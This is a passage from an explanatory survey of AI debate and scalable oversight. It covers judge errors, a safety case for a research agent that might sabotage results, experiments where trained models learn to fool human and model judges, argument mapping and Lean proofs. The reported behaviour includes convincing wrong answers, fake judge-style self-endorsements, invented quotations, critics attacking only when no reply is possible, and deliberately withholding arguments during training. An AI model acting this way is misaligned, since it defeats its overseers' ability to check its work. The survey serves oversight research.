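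Even rare mistakes by the judge could matter in Li and colleagues' protocol. Suppose the judge gets 2 per cent of the final claims wrong at random, and a developer accepts Alice's answer only if she wins all 190 runs. An honest Alice would succeed about 2 per cent of the time, since 0.98¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.02. The developer could instead measure how often she loses. An honest Alice would lose 2 per cent of the runs and a dishonest one at least 3.5 per cent, but telling them apart reliably would take well over a thousand runs.

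More runs do not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the judge always accepts a certain statistical error, and Alice builds an argument whose false sub-claims all depend on that error. Bob's random picks will find one of them as often as the theorem guarantees, but the judge will approve it. Low sensitivity gives some protection if the judge's error affects only a few sub-claims, because a few wrong answers can't overturn the conclusion, but it doesn't help if Alice can choose sub-claims that all depend on the error. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate works when the judge errs on a limited set of questions.

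Wrong verdicts can do additional damage during training. In the framework of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, suppose the best learner makes at most d mistakes when the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, though a learner can always keep the expected number to at most 16 × k × d. With ordinary labelled examples, k wrong labels would add only about k mistakes, plus a smaller term. Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate because the learner sees only a verdict on the arguments, never the true answer. These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts can come at the most harmful moments, and the framework does not require arguments to be robust.

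### Using debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

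The case depends on four claims. First, the agent has learned through training to play the debate game well. Second, an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers. Third, its error rate stays low after deployment because the company keeps training it through debate. Fourth, the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. As an extra check on the final paper, a version of the model debates it several times, and the company uses it only if every debate ends with the paper judged true.

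Stability is part of the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate in which a judge examines every branch of argument and counterargument. This would take far too much computation to run, so the actual debate has to approximate its answer. The safety case needs the exhaustive debate to reach the truth, even when its inputs are slightly wrong. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support this stability requirement and left that part of their diagram of evidence blank. They also had no reliable way to rule out an agent that deliberately avoids certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. They concluded that nobody could yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

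The sketch also describes how an invalid argument can survive a debate in which the judge makes no mistakes. A debater could define a term differently in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim in a branch would never compare the definitions. In the earlier ladder example, the load test and the warning label could come up in different branches, and each claim would be acceptable under its own definition of "safe". Cross-examination can expose this, but it is not part of prover-estimator debate. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine the two.

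## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Training can make a rare trick common if the judge accepts it more often than other answers. Suppose a model uses a misleading trick in 1 per cent of its answers, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those answers and 50 per cent of the rest. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it, the ratio of tricks to ordinary answers is multiplied by 1.8 each round. The trick would appear in 78 per cent of answers after ten rounds and 99 per cent after fifteen. Real training algorithms don't follow this rule exactly, but they also reward answers the judge accepts, whether the answers are right or the judge was fooled.

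### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. As is usual in RLHF, it was rewarded based on a prediction of people's approval. In the other, the model wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed two simple tests, which were meant to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked programs. People then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

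| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the models were barely more accurate.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing and its fallacies were subtler. Looking for contradictions seemed to help the judges of the detective stories, but training can remove the contradictions from an argument whose conclusion is still wrong.

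When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore caused the problem, rather than training itself. Judges had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words, and might have been misled less often with more time.

### Training against a model judge

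Training against a model judge can also make answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school mathematics questions, marked its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on those marks. This is a form of self-play without an opposing debater. The share of answers the model passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

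The gap between approval and accuracy equals

(share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share correct × share of correct answers rejected).

The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. In this experiment that limit was about 80 points, and the gap reached 74. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer with little reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it was right about 84 per cent of the time and the gap was 9 points. The danger is greatest on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

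The wrong answers also fooled judges not used in training. One such judge, a larger model, accepted 57 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 77 per cent afterwards. Zhou then tried rewarding only answers that three judges from different model families all accepted. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 per cent, so a panel that is hard to fool at first may be fooled more often as training continues. Making a judge commit to its own answer first almost eliminated the problem, but this works only if the judge can solve the question. Zhou treats debate as a separate case, because an opponent may expose the error.

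Ordinary tests of a judge may not show that models will learn to exploit it in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a stronger model's scores on general requests such as writing tasks. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the stronger model only slightly more than the best judge that scored immediately. During training, though, models learned to exploit every judge that scored immediately, and using a larger judge only delayed this. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores from the stronger model, but by misleading it instead of carrying out the request.

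*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) tested whether the speed and extent of judge hacking depend on the judge's ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the model being trained. It used 12 pairings of small models, with judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply by the end. Size alone was a poor predictor of how deeply a judge would be fooled, since three judges of similar size from different families lost about 37, 67 and 85 per cent of their initial ability to reject wrong answers.

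The evidence on speed is weaker. If the judge's lead determined how quickly it lost its ability to reject wrong answers, a judge with a larger lead should keep that ability longer. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead lost half of that ability 3.5 times sooner. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to settle the question. Only one of the judges was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge solved problems about as well as the model did, so the study provides little evidence about supervising a more capable system.

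The successful wrong answers contained simple errors. In one, a model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, an error the judge could have caught by redoing the sum.

### Adding a critic

The best evidence on whether an opponent prevents judge hacking comes from the August 2026 experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both Alice and Bob. The model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems on its own, and the model started slightly below this but soon overtook the judge.

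The researchers trained the model in three ways and tested it on problems that it had not trained on.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the other two methods, or about 45 per cent. More importantly, after accuracy peaked, it stayed close to its highest level with Bob, but without him it fell while Alice's reward kept rising. A developer with no true answers to check against would not know when to stop training.

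To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is

(65 × 20 − 10 × 5) ÷ √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25) ≈ 0.63.

If Alice learns to get 25 of the wrong solutions accepted, the coefficient falls to about 0.15, even though the judge now approves 90 solutions instead of 75. In the experiment, it fell steadily without Bob and held up much longer with him.

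Without Bob, Alice learned to endorse her own solution in remarks written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such remarks, and by 60 per cent of the way, nearly all did. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of the accepted solutions leaves out cases. In the problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

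Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. She assumed that the secretary would then type letter 9 first and the rest from the top down, so she answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or be absent, so there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one. The total over all 128 piles is 704. The judge accepted Alice's answer. Its summary put letter 9 last, where Alice had put it first, and did not mention that both orders are possible.

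In a debate about another problem, Alice needed a cubic equation to have three positive solutions. She checked one necessary condition and treated it as sufficient. Bob pointed out in under 100 words that the equation has only one real solution at the value she had chosen, and the judge ruled against her.

Making the steps easier to check did not help by itself. When Kenton and colleagues had Alice write short numbered steps without a critic, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics. It may also have encouraged the judge to check each step separately, but they did not test this.

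The advantage of debate is probably real but hard to measure. The comparison pools four debate runs and three without Bob. It also treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent, which exaggerates the certainty. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training could explain some of the delay in judge hacking, though it is less clear why slower training would raise the peak.

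### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the experiment that accuracy then collapsed. Bob has an advantage because he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any objection he might make.

The researchers therefore limited Bob's critiques, but not his private reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for going over. The limit kept the game balanced, but Bob still used capital letters and called minor faults catastrophic. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved the same way when told to attack.

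Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest Bob because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. His attacks serve their purpose if they make her answers more accurate. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the 150-word limit may prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw. Showing in 150 words that a term changes its meaning between distant passages of a long report would be much harder than saying that letter 9 might arrive later.

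A rebuttal from Alice helped when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This judge was least reliable with no critic, more reliable with Bob, and most reliable when Alice could also reply. With the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched what debate had achieved with the normal judge. In the debates, Bob invented quotations, and Alice responded with accusations in capital letters.

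In another test, the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. She did so at first but later learned to solve the problems instead, probably because this was an easier way to win. The same thing happened without Bob, so debate doesn't fully explain the change.

### A less reassuring experiment

In another 2026 experiment, mentioned earlier, the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language. The proposer also became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because it rejected more and more correct solutions. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to agree at first and attack in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

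A proposer can improve even as the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge first accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 50 per cent of wrong ones, and later accepts 30 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. The judge then rejects most correct solutions, but training still favours them because a correct solution earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

Critique length may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. In the less successful one, the critic could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar takeover by the critic when they set no length limit. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, since Bob also spoke last in their main experiment.

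Kenton and colleagues also emphasise that the other group's model could already solve most of its problems, whereas their own problems were harder and left more real errors to find. If 90 per cent of solutions are correct, an honest critic deserves to win at most 10 per cent of debates, so critics have an incentive to invent faults. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, and the other group's main results came from a single random seed, so the explanation remains uncertain.

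### Whether the critic needs training

Training the critic is expensive and encourages it to manipulate the judge, so an untrained critic would be preferable if it worked as well. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 with best-of-N selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one the judge likes most. This imitates some effects of training without changing the model. If ten answers are drawn at random from a pool of 50, with repeats allowed, the judge's favourite has a 1 − (49/50)¹⁰ chance of being selected, or about 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw.

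The group generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this drop. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference overall.

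A critique can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one programming problem, a walker moves at random between connected points until it has visited them all, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves. The proposer's formula gave 6 for a start point with two neighbours. In a critique that completely convinced the judge, the critic said the true answer was 4. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The critic was right that the formula fails, but the true answer is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four moves on average.

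Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, critics that were not trained alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-N selection starts afresh on every question, so a proposer cannot learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next. A proposer in training can, and Kenton and colleagues found that learning to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. An untrained critic may be enough when the judge makes occasional mistakes, but not when the proposer has learned to exploit those mistakes over thousands of debates.

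### Right answers without valid arguments

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge ruled on Alice's final answer, so she was supposed to win whenever it was right, even if Bob had shown exactly where her argument failed. The one exception was that citing an advanced result without proof counted as an error. The rise from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent therefore means that Alice gave correct answers more often, but it doesn't show that her arguments became valid. She was still taking shortcuts late in training, and some of Bob's successful critiques pointed to steps she really had skipped.

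Ruling on the answer also makes the judge's task harder. A judge who finds a flaw in a solution knows that the argument has failed, but still has to work out whether the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of debate's intended advantage, since checking one disputed step should be easier than solving the problem.

They also trained Bob separately, using the true answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

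## Argument maps and formal proofs

A judge reading prose has to work out how the claims fit together while following the sentences. An argument map is a diagram that shows which claims support or attack which others, so the judge can check what supports each claim and whether that support is enough.

### Mapping a short argument

Suppose the manager of a library makes this argument for opening on Sundays:

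1. Last month, visitors made 95 per cent of loans on the self-service machines.
2. So visitors can borrow books without help from staff.
3. When a machine breaks down, the telephone help line gets it working within ten minutes.
4. So a breakdown won't stop people borrowing for long.
5. So the library can lend books with no staff in the building.
6. So the library can open on Sundays with no staff in the building.

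A reader can map the argument by starting from the conclusion and working backwards. Claim 6 rests only on claim 5, which needs both 2 and 4. Claim 2 rests on 1, and claim 4 rests on 3. The reader then asks what else must be true for each link to hold.

| Link | What the link also needs |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | Visitors used the machines without help from staff |
| From 3 to 4 | The help line is open whenever the library is |
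| From 2 and 4 to 5 | Staff don't have to fetch any of the books |
| From 5 to 6 | Visitors need staff only for borrowing |

The manager could check the first three assumptions by watching the machines and calling the help line. The fourth is false, because someone has to deal with a fire alarm or a lost child. Even if claims 1 to 5 were all true, the library would still need staff. Readers can easily miss the change from lending books to opening the building when the argument is in prose, but the map shows it as a separate link that depends on an unsupported assumption.

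Circular support is also easy to see on a map, because the arrows form a loop however far apart the claims are in the text. Contradictory premises are harder to spot, since they may be on separate branches with nothing to connect them.

### Warrants, reasons and objections

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of a single step. The grounds are the facts offered, the claim is the conclusion, and the warrant is the general rule connecting the two. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably" shows how strong the step is, and a rebuttal gives the exceptions. In the step from 1 to 2, the warrant is that people who use a machine with staff nearby could also use it alone, and the rebuttal is "unless the staff were helping them".

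An argument can have true grounds and still fail because of a bad warrant. Writers often omit the warrant, as *GroundWork* (2026) points out, so a judge who checks only the written sentences may never consider it.

Toulmin's scheme covers one step at a time, while the argument maps that the philosopher Tim van Gelder and others use in teaching connect many. Reasons for a claim appear under a green "because" and objections under a red "however". Dashed borders mark unstated assumptions. The maps group claims that support a conclusion only in combination and keep independent reasons separate, which shows how much an objection weakens the argument. In the earlier argument about driving to work, closing the only road defeats the argument, but a fault in one of the two cars doesn't.

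An opponent can also undercut an argument, which means accepting every premise and attacking the inference. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." An opponent could reply that the lawn is dry, or could undercut the argument by agreeing that it is wet and pointing out that the sprinkler ran overnight. A debater needs an undercut to defeat an argument whose premises are all true.

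### Which arguments survive attack

Once a map shows which arguments attack which, a simple rule can determine which to accept. Phan Minh Dung set out the rule in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which attack which. An argument A is acceptable with respect to a set S if members of S attack every argument that attacks A. F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. A cautious reader starts with the empty set, applies F repeatedly until nothing changes, and accepts the result, which is called the grounded extension.

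Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. It has three arguments:

- i₁: Your government is blocking negotiations, because it doesn't recognise mine.
- a: Your government doesn't recognise mine either.
- i₂: But your government is a terrorist government.

The first two attack each other. The third attacks a, because it would justify I's government in refusing recognition. Nothing attacks i₂, so the calculation is

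F(∅) = {i₂}, F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, F({i₁, i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}.

The cautious reader accepts i₂ first, then i₁ because i₂ defends it, and rejects a. Without i₂, the reader would accept neither i₁ nor a, because each attacks the other and nothing else defends either one.

Dung's rule would have helped the judges in the physics debates, who lost track of which objections still needed an answer. But the rule does not depend on the content of the arguments. In the example, i₂ wins because A did not reply, whether or not the accusation is true. An invalid argument also survives if the opponent can't find its flaw. A critic that saves its attack for the last speech, as one learned to do in training, would win automatically.

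### Whether maps help people reason

Most research on argument mapping is about students who learn to draw maps themselves. In *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, van Gelder (2015) argues that mapping should improve their reasoning, because arguments are complex and pictures help people cope with complexity. He adds that few teachers have the necessary skills.

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) tested a mapping course at Princeton University in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Over 12 weeks, 105 first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and got individual feedback. Another 56 first-year students did not take the course. Both groups took logical reasoning tests from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester.

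Students on the argument-mapping course answered an average of 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.5 more. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.37 to 1.04). A grader who did not know which students had taken the course compared 15 essays by its students with 44 from a lecture course. The mapping students' essays were better by 0.87 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 1.48).

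Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the groups at random, though they tried to recruit a comparison group from people who had wanted a place on the course. The mapping students had slightly lower scores at the start, and allowing for this reduces their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5. A more serious problem is that the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that weekly practice and feedback might have worked just as well without diagrams. They also cite other recent mapping studies that found only slight improvements on the LSAT questions.

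A debate judge would usually read someone else's map, without 12 weeks of practice. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a closer situation with 204 people online. Participants answered questions with the help of a language model's reasoning, shown as either text or an interactive map. The researchers generated both versions from the same map, so the content was similar.

On verbal reasoning problems, the map improved calibration (how well people's trust in the model matched whether it was right), especially on harder questions. On visual problems, the map made calibration worse. People preferred the less effective format in both cases, finding maps more demanding on verbal problems and more engaging on visual ones. Judges' preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether a debate should include maps.

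The size of the maps may also be a problem. While designing the system, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people, who wanted short labels and complained about large diagrams. One suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each, or 20 boxes at most. Barnes and Christiano's map of an honest physics argument had around 30 claims, and it was incomplete.

### Maps drawn by language models

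Training would involve thousands of debates, so a model would have to draw the maps. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that uses OpenAI's models to turn text into maps. On 42 textbook arguments, each a few sentences long, it identified the main conclusion 92.5 per cent of the time and got 80.6 per cent of the links right. The second figure excludes arguments where the system's map and the textbook's shared fewer than two claims.

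The system's F1 score for links on student essays was only 0.4 out of 100, largely because the scoring required it to mark exactly the same stretches of text as the human annotators. When the researchers supplied the claims, the score was still only 22.9. The maps also varied considerably between runs on the same text.

The system is designed not to allow loops, which makes some invalid arguments harder to find. When it looks for support for a claim, it considers only claims not yet on the map, and if it finds a loop later, it merges the claims into one box. In the earlier example, where a firm, its auditor and a regulator vouch for one another, the map would therefore not show the circularity that makes the argument invalid.

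Models also have trouble telling support from attack. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini models label pairs of claims from student essays as support, attack or unrelated. The best macro-F1 was 58.5 out of 100. For attacks alone, the F1 was 42.7, though the test included only 42 attacks. The best method had models debate only the 14 per cent of pairs where the first model was unsure. Debating every pair gave a macro-F1 of 56.1, slightly worse than asking one stronger model. Both claims in each pair came from the same paragraph, so the test did not cover links between distant passages, where a judge most needs help.

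Wording can mislead a model about the links between arguments. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) found that a prompted model often relied on superficial verbal cues. About 18 per cent of the attacks it identified had speakers attacking their own arguments, which people seldom mean to do. A method that also used the model's internal probabilities reduced this share to 7 per cent.

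Longer debates are harder to map. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reconstruct the links between the arguments in each act of the play *Twelve Angry Men* from a plain list of those arguments. The best average F1 was 0.71 for an act with 11 arguments, but about 0.55 for acts with 33 and 39. These were mostly 2024 models, so current ones would probably do better.

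*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested models on 2,417 questions that require combining several facts. When given the steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked them almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.994. The table shows the share of correct links that models recovered when they had to find the steps themselves.

| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions | Four-step questions |
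|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.0% | 88.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.0% | 63.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% |

Deciding what the steps are seems harder than connecting them. Even when given the steps, Llama also tended to skip an intermediate one and draw an arrow straight to the final answer. A judge reading such a map would not see the step that needed checking. Four steps is also very short for an argument, and nobody wrote these questions to hide a flaw.

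An accurate map can show how far an error spreads. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) links each step of a solution to the earlier steps it depends on and checks it using only those steps. It then follows the links to find steps that are correct in themselves but depend on an earlier mistake. This could help judges like the o3-based grader, which gave partial credit to proofs that depended entirely on a false claim.

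Automatic methods for supplying missing premises can hide a gap in an argument. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), the model receives a premise, a claim and a label marking whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it, then writes the steps in between. A model given the assumption that a claim follows is unlikely to detect that it doesn't.

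*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) goes further by translating the completed argument into logic and using a solver to test whether it is valid. But any argument becomes valid with the extra premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". The library argument would pass this test as soon as the model added "visitors need staff only for borrowing", and someone would still have to notice that this premise is false.

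### Whether separate findings join up

Arguments about the safety or usefulness of an AI system often combine studies by different people. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) proposes a way to check whether one study's result can serve as the next one's starting point. The analyst describes both in five fields and compares them:

- the object, such as a bare model or a product built on it
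- the population of cases
- the conditions
- the outcome measured
- the period

If any field differs, the argument needs further evidence to account for the difference. In the library argument, the conditions differ because visitors made last month's loans while staff were in the building.

Reynolds constructs an example about legal research. In one study, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches for cases itself. These findings don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, although that conclusion is tempting. The first study didn't test searching, and the second counted only invented citations. If the product misses an important case in 20 per cent of memos and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are defective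 even though both findings are true.

Two studies can also match in every field and still not combine. Suppose two AI systems each draft 1,000 memos, of which 180 are defective from the weaker system and 20 from the stronger. Reviewers catch 180 of the 200 defective memos, or 90 per cent. If the weaker system's errors are obvious and the stronger system's are subtle, the reviewers might catch 175 of the first and only 5 of the second, leaving 5 defective memos from the weaker system and 15 from the stronger. Applying the 90 per cent rate to each system would wrongly predict 18 and 2.

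The calculation needed, for each system, the chance that a defect survives review, but the study reported only an average. Comparing the five fields would not reveal this mismatch, and Reynolds acknowledges that finding such problems takes knowledge of the subject. Sometimes it is better to avoid the chain. A law firm could learn what it wants to know by checking a sample of its own reviewed memos instead of relying on the benchmark.

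### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a computer can check it. Lean, a widely used language of this kind, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the stated assumptions and earlier results. Unlike a judge reading prose, Lean also checks how the steps combine. A term can't change its meaning partway through, a proof by cases has to cover every case, and a result can't be used to prove itself.

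Lean can therefore guarantee that an argument is valid even when it is far too long for anyone to read. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that they certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

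People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state once Lean has the necessary definitions. Checking is harder when a model translates thousands of statements from ordinary language.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the danger with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its boundary points.) One faulty translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. That version is false, so a prover would fail to prove it. Another swaps the quantifiers, so instead of requiring one point where the function is at least as large as everywhere else, it requires only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially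 true because the two points can be the same. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and a careless reader might think that the original theorem had been proved.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations are faithful. Their best-equipped system, an AI agent with access to Lean, translated 87.2 per cent of 227 university-level statements into code that Lean could process. Only 57.7 per cent of the 227 had translations that Lean could process and that both model judges accepted as faithful. The judges rejected some faithful translations, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Feedback from Lean produced most of the agent's gain in code that Lean could process, but nearly half of that gain was code that the judges rejected as unfaithful to the original statement.

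Mistranslation is especially harmful when the purpose is to find errors. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered thousands of steps from mathematical solutions to make them invalid, then tested whether eight systems preserved the errors when translating the steps into Lean. The four systems trained specially for translation often turned an invalid step into a statement that Lean could prove, and those best at translating valid steps did so most often. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less often.

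In one problem, where 3ˣ = 5, the researchers made a step false by changing 45 to 51. A system called Kimina translated x as a natural number instead of a real one. No natural number satisfies that equation, so any claim about every such x is true, including the translated version of the false step.

Translating a solution into Lean one step at a time also loses much of Lean's advantage. If x is a real number in one step and a natural number in another, Lean may accept both steps without checking that they fit together. Lean can guarantee the whole argument only if all of it is written in Lean.

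Even then, the proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Lean could confirm that the library can open without staff if visitors need staff only for borrowing, but it cannot check whether visitors need staff for anything else.

### Misleading maps

A debater trained to win could learn to draw misleading maps, just as it could learn to write misleading prose. The library manager could leave out the assumption that visitors need staff only for borrowing. The manager could also hide the faulty link by merging claims 5 and 6 into one box labelled "The library can run without staff". Short labels, which people asked for in the design interviews, make this easier. Wang and colleagues warn that a graph may make flawed reasoning look more credible, and their results on visual problems show that a format can impair people's judgment even when they like it.

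The objection is strongest when one side draws the map and the judge only reads it. If the opponent can edit the map too, he can split the merged box or add the missing assumption, and the manager then has to defend it. Editing the map is easier than explaining the gap in a speech, because the judge can see which link is in dispute. But this works only if the opponent notices the gap. When neither side can find the flaw, the map will look complete, and the judge may trust it more than the same argument in prose.

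None of the mapping experiments described here involved a debater trained to mislead, so it is unclear which effect would be larger. As a simple precaution, the judge could write down the exact conclusion before the debate starts and let neither side reword it. The manager would then have to connect the argument to "The library can open on Sundays with no staff in the building", and a debater using Lean could not substitute an easier theorem.

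## Training judges to check the whole argument

Most of the model judges described so far were general-purpose models following written instructions. Researchers can also train a model, often called a verifier, specifically to judge solutions. What it learns depends on the reward. Early verifiers learned to predict whether a solution ended in the right answer, so Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem would have counted as a good example, because the theorem is true. A verifier that learns from labels on individual sentences may miss a forgotten case, because there is no sentence to mark as wrong.

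### Rewards for judging each step

The best-known collection of step labels, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels from human annotators. A cheaper method has a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations do, the step scores well. The score measures whether the step is a good place to continue from, not whether it follows from earlier steps. The method also doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

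*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from Lean instead. Claude models wrote each proof as a series of prose steps, each paired with its Lean version. The models had no access to Lean's results on these steps, so the mistakes were genuine. Steps before the first one Lean rejected were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. A second model separated mathematical errors from syntax errors. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The verifier trained on them reads only the prose.

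These labels carry some information about the whole argument, because Lean checks each step as part of a complete formal proof and because missing cases are one of the six kinds of mathematical error in the data.

Let R₁ be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R₂ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Let V be 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, the reward is

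0.7 × R₁ × R₂ + 0.3 × V.

Because R₁ and R₂ are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step the same label gets no reward for its labels unless the first step is wrong.

The table compares four versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The rows use different measures, all out of 100, so scores are comparable only within a row.

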